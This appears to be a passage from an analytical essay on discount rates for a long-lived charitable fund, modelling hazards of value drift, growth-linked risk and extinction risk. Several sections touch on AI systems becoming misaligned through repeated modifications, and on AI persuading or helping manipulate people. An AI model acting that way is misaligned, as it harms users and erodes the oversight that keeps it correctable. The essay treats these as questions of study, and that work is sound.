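The effective rate climbs to about 0.7% near year 165 and then falls back to 0.1%. It rises at first because one of the two possible hazards is growing, and the founder learns little from the fund's survival during the first century, when it would probably stay intact under either hazard. The rate falls later because the fund would be so unlikely to survive the growing hazard that, if it is still intact, it almost certainly faces the constant one.

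An extension of Weitzman's mathematics gives the point at which the effective rate stops rising and starts falling. The yearly change in the effective rate equals the average yearly increase in the possible hazards minus the variance of those hazards, both calculated with the same weights as the effective rate. When every possible hazard is constant, only the variance remains, so the rate can only fall. Here the average increase is larger than the variance until about year 165, so the rate rises until then and falls afterward.

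The earlier losses are permanent even though the discount rate returns to 0.1%, so after year 250 a benefit has about half the weight it would have if the hazard were certain to stay constant. The average rate between today and a given year peaks at 0.41% near year 210 and is still 0.17% in year 1000. A founder can therefore use a near-zero rate to compare two benefits in the 2300s, but needs a higher one to compare either of them with a benefit today.

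The probability the founder gives the constant path affects the size of the peak more than the eventual rate. If that probability is only 10%, the effective rate reaches 2.5% around year 190 before returning to 0.1%, and distant benefits keep about a tenth of the weight they would otherwise have. Weitzman notes that the result is still approximately right if low rates last for a very long time rather than for ever, although it will eventually fail.

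What the result does require is some chance of a hazard that stays low. Suppose instead that the founder is sure that the hazard will grow by 2% a year and is unsure only about its starting level. Halevy analyses this case for human lifetimes, where people differ in frailty but everyone's risk of death rises with age. With Sozou's exponential distribution for the starting hazard and a mean of 0.1%, the discount factor becomes

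1 / (1 + 0.05 × (exp(0.02t) − 1))

which is 0.76 in year 100 and 0.27 in year 200. The effective rate is 0.56% in year 100, 1.5% in year 200 and 1.9% in year 300, and it levels off at 2%, the growth rate of the hazard. Survival is still evidence that the starting hazard was low, but the evidence accumulates only fast enough to stop the rate from rising further. In Halevy's model with this distribution, the effective rate falls over time only if the average starting hazard is larger than the hazard's growth rate, and here it is twenty times smaller.

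Whether the founder thinks the risk could stop growing therefore matters more than the exact estimate of today's risk. A modest chance that the risk never grows brings the rate for distant choices back to 0.1%. If the founder sees no chance of that, the long-run rate stays near 2%, even if the founder strongly suspects that today's risk is tiny.

### Partial and reversible losses

In all these figures, value compromise means a total and permanent loss. If the loss is partial, the earlier formula S(t) + (1 − S(t))v applies, and the weight levels off at v. With the rising hazard and v at 0.2, the weight is 0.78 in year 100, 0.25 in year 200 and 0.20 from about year 250.

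The discount rate then behaves much as it did under even odds. The rate for one more year climbs to about 1.5% near year 175 and drops to 0.04% by year 250, even though the hazard has passed 14%. The arithmetic is identical to giving a 20% chance to a path with no hazard. The situation is much worse, though, because the rate is near zero only when almost every possible future has already lost the founder's values.

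If a compromised fund does a tenth as much harm as the intact fund would have done good, so that v is −0.1, the weight reaches zero in about year 195 with the rising hazard and in about year 2400 with a constant hazard of 0.1%. After that the weight is negative, which no discount rate can represent because a discount factor is always positive.

For reversible losses, let a be the yearly chance that an intact fund loses its purpose, and b the yearly chance that a compromised fund recovers it. If P is the chance that the fund is intact, then P falls by aP each year through new losses and rises by b(1 − P) through repairs. These balance when P = b/(a + b). A fund that starts intact approaches that level according to

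P(t) = b/(a + b) + [a/(a + b)] × exp(−(a + b)t)

If values are lost at a rate of 1% a year and repaired at the same rate, the chance that they are intact is 57% after a century and 51% after two, and it never falls below 50%. Without repair, it would be 37% and then 14%. With repair, the discount rate starts at 1% and declines toward zero, even though the risk of loss stays at 1% a year.

A rising loss rate removes this floor, because b/(a + b) shrinks as a grows. In the running example, with a repair rate fixed at 1% a year, the chance of being intact is about 80% in year 100, 23% in year 200 and 2.5% in year 300. If losses were permanent, the chances in years 200 and 300 would be far lower, at 7% and 2 in a billion. With repairs, the discount rate rises a little above 2% and then settles at 2% instead of continuing to climb, because once losses are much more frequent than repairs, P is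 close to b/a and shrinks at the same rate as a grows.

If the repair rate also grew by 2% a year, its ratio to the loss rate would stay the same and P would settle at 91%. Faster change would produce more frequent losses but also faster recoveries, and the long-run discount rate would be zero. Lock-in would instead reduce both rates to zero and freeze P at whatever level it had reached.

The formula assumes that a repaired fund is as good as one that never failed. This is reasonable if the fund lent to the wrong people for thirty years but kept its capital. It is not reasonable if the people who captured it emptied its accounts, so a founder should count that kind of loss in the hazard of permanent failure.

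### Whether later trustees will keep to the plan

People whose discount rate changes over time sometimes abandon their own plans. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of someone choosing in February between seven hours of work on a tax return on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Most people would probably choose 1 April, but when 1 April comes they are inclined to put the work off. A founder might worry that trustees will also abandon their plans if the discount rate rises from 0.1% to over 5%.

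If the hazard is tied to calendar dates, trustees have no reason to reverse the founder's choice later, because the ratio between two later survival probabilities stays the same. Suppose the founder uses the rising hazard to compare 10 units of benefit in year 150 with 12 units in year 160. The expected benefits are 3.85 and 3.70, so the founder chooses year 150, and trustees who find the fund intact in year 100 will make the same choice.

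But suppose the trustees in year 100 reuse the founder's table of discount factors from the beginning, so that the rate depends on the delay from their own date. They give year 150, which is 50 years away, a weight of 0.92, and year 160, which is 60 years away, a weight of 0.89. The two benefits are now worth 9.2 and 10.7, so the trustees postpone the spending. They have made a factual mistake, because the hazard in year 100 is 0.74%, not 0.1%. A pure time preference that depended on delay would cause the same reversal without any factual mistake.

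Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three easily confused properties. Preferences are stationary if delaying two benefits equally never changes which one is better. They are time-invariant if people at every date judge benefits in the same way by their distance from that date. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated benefits does not depend on when someone makes it. Any two properties imply the third. When a rising hazard is tied to the calendar, preferences are time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. If every generation instead restarts the table, preferences are time-invariant but not stationary, so they cannot be time-consistent.

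Halevy's earlier paper proves that consistency requires a constant pure time preference but does not restrict how the hazard changes. The proof also covers an unknown hazard, as long as people update their beliefs when they find that the loss has not happened. With Sozou's formula and k at 1%, a benefit in year 200 has two thirds of the weight of one in year 100. Trustees who find the fund intact in year 100 and update properly get the same ratio, but they would get one half if they restarted the formula.

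Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that, in Sozou's model, someone who sees that the loss hasn't happened should become more patient than they had planned to be. This claim is too strong if they have learned nothing else, because their original plan already accounted for what they would infer from the loss not happening.

Updating depends on being able to tell that the fund is intact. This is easy for a blackbird looking at a bush, but trustees whose values have drifted may sincerely believe they are still loyal, and they would take the fund's apparent survival as evidence of a low hazard. The founder's own calculation avoids this problem because it averages over the possible hazards in advance and doesn't rely on a report from year 100.

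People sometimes reverse a plan because their preferences have changed, not because of how they discount. Halevy ran classroom experiments in which students chose between money at one date and a little more a week later. About half of those whose choices were inconsistent over time had stationary preferences, meaning that their patience did not depend on the delay. Their preferences must therefore have changed between the experiment's two sessions, perhaps because some of them needed cash. Trustees whose values drift reverse plans for a similar reason. A founder can include the chance of such a change in the hazard rate, but no choice of discount rate will make the later trustees agree with the plan.

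## Whether to count the risk per year or per unit of change

A hazard rate per year measures exposure to risk by elapsed time. This works for asteroid strikes, which are no more likely in an eventful century than in a quiet one. It works less well for values, because trustees change their minds partly in response to changes around them. A fund's purpose may therefore change more in a decade of upheaval than in a century when life changes little.

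The economist Robin Hanson has applied this idea to discounting. The researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes Hanson's view that "altruistic discount rates should scale with actual rates of change" rather than with an arbitrary external clock.

Hanson could mean that people matter less the more the world has changed before their birth, which is pure time preference measured per unit of change instead of per year. He could also mean that values are less likely to survive the more the world changes, a claim that evidence could support or refute.

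### A constant risk per doubling

World output is a convenient measure of change, and an economic doubling is the time in which it doubles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each doubling brings a 2% chance of value compromise, however long the doubling takes. The chance that the values survive N doublings is then 0.98 to the power N. If output grows at a yearly rate g, it doubles ln(1 + g)/ln 2 times a year, so the yearly hazard is

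0.0202 × ln(1 + g)/ln 2

where 0.0202 is −ln(0.98).

| Growth of output | Length of a doubling | Yearly hazard | Weight after 100 years | Time for 30 doublings | Weight after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 0.09% | 0.92 | 703 years | 0.55 |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 0.28% | 0.76 | 218 years | 0.55 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 0.76% | 0.47 | 79 years | 0.55 |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 2.0% | 0.13 | 30 years | 0.55 |

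Faster growth raises the yearly rate but doesn't change the chance of reaching a given stage of development with the values intact. Its effect on a founder's plan therefore depends on whether the benefit is due at a set date or at a set stage of development. If a fund is to vaccinate children in a hundred years, growth of 30% instead of 3% halves the weight of the benefit. If it is to pay for the first settlement on another planet, whenever technology permits, the speed of growth doesn't affect that weight, because the same changes have to come first.

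If the risk is 2% per doubling, the discount rate on wellbeing stays below 0.1% a year only if growth is below about 3.5%. A founder who expects much faster growth can therefore keep a near-zero yearly rate only if the risk per doubling is smaller.

The hazard is about 0.03 times the growth rate. If population is constant, adding it to Ramsey's formula therefore changes the discount rate as much as raising η from 1 to 1.03 would. But the hazard also lowers the weight given to future wellbeing, which a higher η does not.

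Thirty doublings multiply output by about a billion, so growth may run into physical limits. If output could double only 60 more times, the chance of survival would never fall below 30%, and the discount rate would drop to zero after the last doubling. With a constant risk per calendar year, the chance of survival would keep falling toward zero.

### What makes values change

All of this assumes that values change in step with output, and Garfinkel offers some support for this from history. People's values changed as farming spread, but to a significant degree these changes resulted from technological and economic change rather than causing it. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become stricter. Garfinkel argues that no generation really chooses the future as long as competition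 is strong or random drift is substantial.

Garfinkel's intuitive estimate is that, without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. This leaves room for much change from other causes. India, for instance, has had far more vegetarians than southern China for centuries, despite a similar climate and similar crops. Garfinkel accepts this example and adds that Europe has been mainly Christian, and the Middle East mainly Muslim, for more than a thousand years.

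If some of the risk comes simply from time passing, faster growth can improve the chance of keeping one's values through a given number of doublings. Suppose that at 3% growth, half of the 0.09% yearly hazard comes from growth and half from time passing. At 30% growth, the total hazard is then 0.43% a year, compared with 0.76% if all of it came from growth. Thirty doublings take 79 years instead of 703, so less of the time-based risk accumulates, and the chance of getting through them rises from 55% to 71%.

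The most plausible reason for the risk to depend on calendar time is that new generations replace old ones. Hanson holds that human values change mostly because new people grow up with different values from their parents. If so, longer lives would slow the drift even in a fast-growing economy, and a fund's founder should count handovers between trustees instead of doublings of the economy.

Competition could matter more than either. In a debate in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson argues that growing wealth has eased the pressures that once made people adopt farmers' values, and that people have partly returned to foragers' ways, keeping hierarchy and obedience at work but choosing democracy, travel and art at home. On this account, recent growth has undone some of the change that came with farming. A constant chance of permanent loss per doubling can't represent that reversal,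 so the formula for reversible losses fits better.

Such a reversal may still be hard to bring about on purpose. Hanson's essay *Old Folks See Culture Change* points out that people can repair damaged memories or beliefs through experience and thought, but people whose deep values have changed will not want to change them back. In the foragers' case, the pressure eased without anyone having to plan it. Less competition also doesn't necessarily protect a founder's values, since Garfinkel expects random drift to matter relatively more when selection weakens.

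A random walk would also produce a different pattern of risk. Hanson has compared the long-run trend in values to a random walk with no obvious limit. Suppose a founder accepts any values within a fixed distance of the founder's own, measured on a single scale. A walk that starts in the middle of this range has almost no chance of leaving it at first, and the hazard then climbs towards a constant. If that constant is 2% per doubling, the chance of surviving thirty doublings is 69%, compared with 55% if the hazard were 2% from the start.

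The founder also has to decide which changes count. Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* describes a scheme by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher in which a society can gain or abandon a value, spread it to more of its members, rank it differently against other values, apply it to new things, or alter the standard for achieving it. After ten doublings of output, trustees of a fund for the poor would probably use a much higher poverty line. The founder may not mind that, but would mind if the trustees stopped caring about poverty. Growth could bring many changes in standards and very few abandoned values.

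### Counting changes to AI systems

If AI systems run a fund, output and human generations may not be good guides to the risk. Westover and Khandelwal, in an article for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggest that the more times developers modify AI systems, the more likely the systems are to become misaligned, meaning that they no longer pursue the goals people intended. They compare this drift to a tiny extra incentive for misalignment during training.

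Suppose each modification has a one in 10,000 chance of permanently corrupting the system's goals. With monthly modifications, the hazard is 0.12% a year, and the system has a 79% chance of keeping its goals for 200 years. With daily modifications, the hazard is 3.7% a year, and the chance of keeping its goals that long is less than one in a thousand. World output could grow at the same rate in both cases. A cautious operator can reduce this risk by making fewer updates or checking each one more carefully, but has very little influence over world growth.

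Risk could also be counted per unit of computation, which roughly tracks how much thinking AI systems do. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year while output grew by 3% a year, a 2% risk per doubling of computation would mean a hazard of 2% a year, more than twenty times the hazard from a 2% risk per doubling of output. Anyone who ties the discount rate to change therefore needs to specify which change and explain why it endangers the values in question.

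### A rate that rises and then falls

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has proposed tying the discount rate to the amount of change expected at each date. The rate would rise through the arrival of human-level AI and fall later as technological progress neared its limits. Barnett offers this as a compromise between a fixed rate and the view that the rate should drop to zero once values lock in, a prospect Barnett finds highly speculative.

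The proposal is easy to combine with the 2% risk per doubling of output. Suppose that output grows by 3% a year for 25 years, by 30% a year for the next 20, and by 0.5% a year after that. The yearly discount rate starts at 0.09%, rises to 0.76% during the boom and then falls to 0.015%. By the end of the boom, output has grown about 400-fold, and a benefit arriving then has a weight of 0.84. In year 200 the weight is still 0.82.

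Steady growth of 3% for 200 years would give almost the same weight, 0.84, because the number of doublings is similar. The boom mainly brings the risk forward. The average rate over the whole period is still near zero, at just under 0.1%. A founder who applied the boom's 0.76% to all 200 years would get a weight of 0.22 and might wrongly abandon the fund.

Barnett proposes this because the future becomes harder to predict as more things change. Unpredictability is not quite the same as a hazard, because it lowers the expected benefit only if the surprises are, on balance, bad for the plan. A founder may have no idea what the world of 2200 will look like and still be confident that some trustees will want to treat the sick.

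### Whether AI adds a special danger

Hanson doubts that people who worry about value drift should focus on AI. Human culture is flexible enough to support a wide range of values, and genetic engineering could widen it further. In the near term, Hanson expects AI systems to take on social roles close to those people have now. A reader's comment on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* describes the longer-term view, in which AI systems start out somewhat human-like and keep many human features even after becoming very strange. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson warns that cultural drift is itself a danger, since societies readily change their most basic values even without AI.

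Garfinkel disagrees with Hanson about AI, arguing that human biology creates at least strong biases towards certain values, which AI systems need not share. So someone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values has good reason to look at AI first. Other critics of Hanson add that developers can change an AI system's values with one software update, while each new generation of people inherits much the same nature as the last.

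Hanson does grant that AI may speed up change, and that faster change makes drift worse for people with "intermediate" discount rates. For example, suppose a compromise is certain to come after thirty doublings, which take 703 years at 3% annual growth or 79 years at 30%. Someone who discounts at 0.01% a year gives those dates weights of 0.93 and 0.99, so the speed hardly matters. It also hardly matters at 20% a year, because both weights are practically zero. But at 1% a year, faster growth raises the weight from 0.001 to 0.45, which turns a negligible compromise into a serious one.

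In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, discussed the size of this danger online. Dai argued that even AI systems that try to help their users could corrupt people's values, for instance by putting people in new situations faster than their moral development could keep up, or by producing wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. He put the risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrives within 20 "subjective" years, and considered it comparable to the risk from misaligned AI. Subjective years measure how much thinking and change takes place, so AI could fit several of them into one calendar year.

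Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that superhuman AI would arrive within that time, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. That works out at about 0.3% a year. Christiano thought that trying to influence society's values in other ways was roughly ten times less cost-effective than working on misalignment.

Christiano also set out what a good argument for Dai's worry would require. People's values would have to be so sensitive to their surroundings that one generation's changes might halve the value of the future. AI would have to speed up these changes far more than it speeds up the understanding of how to prevent harmful drift, which Christiano considered perhaps 50% likely. There would also have to be room to improve that understanding before AI arrives, and the improvement would have to reduce the drift by a worthwhile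 amount.

The claim about sensitivity is hard to accept for ordinary change. If every generation halved the value of the future, only about a thousandth would be left after ten generations, roughly the time since Franklin's death. Few people alive today would judge the modern world that harshly. Christiano mentions two possible answers to this objection. Human values may have become robust against familiar kinds of change but not against new ones, or people may have a reason to accept past shifts because they benefited from them. In either case, past drift would be a poor guide to the drift that AI might cause.

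One of Christiano's objections is that people who care about their values can protect them if their AI systems are reliable. These people could think at their own pace, even in complete isolation if necessary, while the systems compete for money and influence on their behalf. Dai pointed out that an AI system that is reliable for one user doesn't protect others, because a system that faithfully serves Alice can help her manipulate Bob.

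Christiano also thought that most people simply don't care much about preventing drift, so research on prevention would do little good. Dai drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if users don't care how their values change, the designers of AI systems have more influence over those changes, so it matters more that they know how to use it well. And if users care only a little, protection that requires little sacrifice becomes especially valuable. Christiano agreed that better understanding could help people who care a little, but still expected lower returns from research.

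Dai, not Christiano, introduced the 2% figure for the loss from value drift in this exchange, apparently by taking a tenth of the 20% loss from misalignment. Dai asked how such a small loss could fit with the view that most people don't care about drift. Christiano replied that the factor of ten compared the cost-effectiveness of working on the two problems, not the amount of value at risk. The 2% was also a share of the whole future's value, so it doesn't support a 2% risk per doubling.

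In a later discussion, Christiano gave a much higher number for a broader problem, people's failure to think well about what they want. Christiano guessed that 10% of the future's potential value would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. Dai guessed the total would easily exceed 50%.

Suppose these losses are chances of total compromise, spread evenly over thirty doublings. Christiano's 20% is then about 0.7% per doubling, and Dai's 50% is about 2.3%. At 3% growth, the yearly rates are 0.03% and just under 0.1%, both near zero. At 30% growth, they are 0.28% and 0.87%, which are not near zero. For a founder choosing a yearly rate, the speed of growth matters more than whether Christiano or Dai is right.

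### When safeguards work at calendar speed

The risk per doubling stays constant only if safeguards speed up along with everything else, and many may not. Court cases take years, elections follow a fixed timetable, and new trustees need time to learn the job. If threats to a fund's values arrive faster while the people who deal with them work at the same speed, each doubling carries more risk than the last.

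Suppose that every doubling brings a 10% chance of a serious threat, which becomes permanent unless people stop it within one doubling time. At 3% growth, they have 23 years to respond and stop 80% of the threats, which leaves the familiar 2% risk per doubling. At 30% growth, they have 2.6 years, and if their chance of success in any given year is the same, they stop 17%. The risk per doubling rises to 8.3% and the yearly hazard to 3.3%. The chance of surviving thirty doublings falls from 55% to 7%, so the speed of growth now matters even to a founder who dates the benefit by stage of development.

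AI could also speed up the safeguards, for example by auditing a fund's decisions every day. Christiano's 50% chance that AI accelerates drift much more than its prevention gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the safeguards are equally likely to keep pace with growth or not to speed up at all, the chance of surviving thirty doublings at 30% growth is about 31%. If they do not speed up, the chance is 7%. Doubling their speed would raise it to only 11%, and they would have to work nearly nine times as fast to bring it back to 55%.

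## Economic models in which technology sets the risk

Some dangers come from technologies that already exist, which a fixed risk per doubling leaves out because it ties risk only to change. Nuclear weapons threaten people in every year that states keep them, even if nobody invents anything new, so a society heading for a safer stage has a reason to get there quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build an economic model of this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their model covers existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, so only some of their results apply to value compromise.

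### Adding up the hazards

In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. A higher level may raise the hazard by making viruses easier to engineer, or lower it by providing better vaccines.

Since survival depends only on the sum of the hazards, the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if that sum is finite. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year has an infinite sum, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Catastrophe is also certain if the hazard falls towards zero too slowly. A hazard of 1/t in year t has an infinite sum, for example, while 1/t² falls fast enough for the sum to be finite.

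Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the same hazards over levels of technology instead of years:

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard at technology level A, whereas δ in Ramsey's formula is pure time preference. Ȧ is the speed of technological progress at that level, so 1/Ȧ is the time society spends there. Each level therefore adds its yearly hazard multiplied by the time spent at that level, and faster progress reduces that time.

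Suppose society must pass through a range of technology levels at which the hazard is 0.5% a year. If this takes 100 years, the hazards add up to 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. If it takes 50 years, they add up to 0.25 and the chance is 78%. People alive at the time may still think the faster route is more dangerous, because it brings them to the risky levels sooner.

Halting technological progress is the worst option in this model, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If the hazards already add up to infinity, a temporary acceleration leaves the sum infinite, though a permanent one may make it finite.

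All of this holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x. The danger from technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, while safety measures that improve with calendar time multiply that danger by x = 1/(1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time and the chance of survival is 14%. If faster research raises k to 1.5 and the safety measures do not speed up, the sum becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. A founder's values could face the same problem if courts and elections keep to their usual timetable during a boom.

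### How wealth could lower the hazard

The simple model gives no reason to expect a safer stage ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in economics, by letting society trade consumption for safety. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and they actually consume a share x of it. They give up the rest by banning risky products or paying for protection, such as systems that detect pandemics. The hazard is

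δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. If technology improves by 1% and policy stays the same, the hazard rises by α%. If society cuts the share it consumes by 1%, the hazard falls by about β%.

The model requires α to be above zero, so that technology is dangerous when nobody responds to it. It also requires β to be larger than α, so that a society can lower the hazard by holding its consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. If β were smaller, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall towards zero. β must also be above 1, which means each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support this last condition with Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's estimate of what $400 billion, about 0.06% of world consumption over ten years, could achieve. The estimate implies a β of at least 87 at today's spending,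 but it doesn't show what the returns would be once a society spends far more.

A planner then chooses x at each date to maximise expected discounted utility. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they could lose is worth less, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard grows with technology. Once they are rich, extra consumption matters little and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

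Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, the elasticity of marginal utility, which is η in Ramsey's formula. The planner balances the benefit of consuming 1% more against the damage from the extra risk. This damage is proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the value of the future has an upper limit, while the benefit of 1% more consumption shrinks towards zero as people get richer. To keep the damage equal to the benefit, the planner has to push the hazard towards zero. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption, so the hazard levels off.

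The table shows the long-run results when technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts at 2%, α is 1 and β is 2.

| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Shrinks by 0.4% of its own size each year | Above zero |
| 1 | About 1/t, so 0.1% in year 1,000 | Zero |
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | Zero |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their main simulation, in line with estimates from macroeconomics. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the hazard in 2024 at about 0.1% to match the Stern Review, and it peaks at about 0.18% around 2049 before declining. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making from 2024 onwards, so this risk would never reduce the weight of a benefit below 0.65, however distant. The 65% is an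 illustration rather than a forecast, because they chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see.

The planner in this simulation discounts the future at 2% a year, which gives a benefit 500 years away a weight of only 0.00005, but still spends enough on safety to give humanity a good chance of lasting. With the simulation's figures, halving the planner's discount rate eventually lowers the hazard at each date by about 43%, while doubling the level of technology lowers it by about 13%. A society's discount rate therefore partly determines the hazard, which in turn affects the rate that anyone planning for the far future should use.

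Faster growth still raises the chance of survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology in 2024 would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten risky years. If people expect faster growth later, they also spend more on safety now, because they have a more valuable future to protect. Very slow growth makes catastrophe eventually certain, since with these figures technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for the total hazard to be finite.

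### The risk of reaching a new level

Some technologies may be dangerous mainly when they first appear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner account for this by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well as the level of technology. If progress becomes 1% faster, the hazard rises by ζ%. When ζ is 1 and each proportional advance is equally dangerous, the model reduces to a constant risk per doubling of technology. The economist Charles Jones has compared this case to Russian roulette, with each advance as one pull of the trigger.

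Without a safety policy, faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. With a policy, faster progress lowers the total risk in more cases, because a planner who faces several dangerous experiments at once will spend more on safety. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's figures.

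This result depends on one sacrifice protecting against several dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this because it works equally well however many laboratories are running experiments, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the effect of speed on this kind of risk remains ambiguous.

If existing technologies and the development of new ones are both dangerous, there may be a safest rate of growth. Suppose that existing technologies bring a hazard of 0.1% a year, and that developing new ones adds a hazard that rises with the square of the growth rate, from 0.02% a year at 2% growth to 0.5% at 10%. The chance of surviving the time it takes technology to improve tenfold is 87% at either growth rate, and it peaks at 90% when growth is about 4.5%. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude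 that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Stopping growth is safest only if existing technologies are harmless.

### Four more centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hazard will fall. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he examines the idea, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. He calls this idea "probably false" in that paper, but in the later version, *High risk, low reward*, he says only that it lacks good support.

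Many people who expect the danger to pass also think that it is very high now. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. Thorstad rounds such figures to 20% a century and asks what follows if the risk never falls. The expected number of further centuries is then

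0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8/0.2 = 4

At a risk of 0.1% a century, the same formula gives 999 centuries. If the second century were worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the whole future at 20% risk would still be worth only 20 times the first century.

A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, slightly above the peak in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. The two views therefore differ little about the danger in this century. They imply very different futures because the risk later falls only in the simulation.

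Thorstad's argument also affects the value of prevention. If the risk is constant, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Prevention is worth much more if the danger will soon pass. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160, which is the value for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period anyway.

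Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that those who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Growing wisdom or better institutions might help, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how they could reduce the risk by a large factor. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but not from an engineered pandemic that travellers could carry between planets.

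Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a safer future, but raises several objections to Aschenbrenner's earlier version of it. One is that consumption caused the risk in that version, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model, technology raises the hazard directly, which addresses that objection.

Another objection is that safety research can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. The newer model doesn't fully address this objection, since it assumes a society can always lower the hazard by spending all further growth on safety.

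Thorstad also doubts that societies will choose the best policy. Safety benefits everyone, so each country would rather leave it to others, and voters and politicians often neglect the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. In an online discussion of the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter pointed out that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest.

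### How likely is lasting safety?

*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay published online in September 2022, reaches a similar conclusion to Thorstad's with a much lower long-run risk. It gives three reasons to expect the danger to persist: old threats remain, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous technologies become cheaper and easier to obtain. The essay says these pressures might raise the risk, but it assumes a constant long-run average.

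The author argues that this century can hardly be more than ten times as dangerous as the long-run average, and estimates the long-run risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. Humanity would then be expected to last another 8,200 years, long enough for about a trillion more people to be born. The author calls these risk estimates weak and says the main aim was to encourage people to calculate expected values.

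Despite the essay's title, an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%, is well within the range that counts as near zero here. Even the essay's higher rate for the next hundred years, 1 in 1,087, is just under 0.1%. Extinction risk at these rates would barely affect the decision of a founder planning 200 years ahead. The disagreement is about whether humanity will last thousands of years or many millions.

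Shulman argued in reply to the essay that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop biological attacks, and settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth. AI systems that reliably follow their instructions could block those that don't and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thought humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a stable, safe state, and put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century.

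At that risk, a safe civilisation lasts 100 million years in expectation. A 50% chance of becoming that safe adds 50 million years to the forecast, about 6,000 times the essay's total. Even a 1 in 12,000 chance would double that total. This is Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates in the long run. The expected future is therefore short only if it is nearly certain that no stable state will ever arrive.

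Another commenter asked how reliably such AI systems could stop attacks, and thought the remaining risk might be 1% to 5% a century. The expected future would then last only about 2,000 to 10,000 years. Shulman answered that the Solar System could support trillions of trustworthy AI systems for every person alive today, so a single rogue system would be hopelessly outnumbered. This plausibly answers the concern about an attack by one system, but it assumes the trillions are trustworthy and will stay that way.

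*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a direct reply to Thorstad, makes a much less optimistic assumption. Its author gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. This could be a benign AI system that suppresses other threats, settlements in space or something nobody has thought of. If there is a 5% chance that risk falls to 0.01% a century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, the expected future is about 500 centuries instead of four. When a reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the expected future would still be about 54 centuries.

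The reply also points out that some dangers may not exist at all. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it will never threaten anyone, however many centuries pass. Treating this danger as a yearly hazard would count the same uncertainty again each year.

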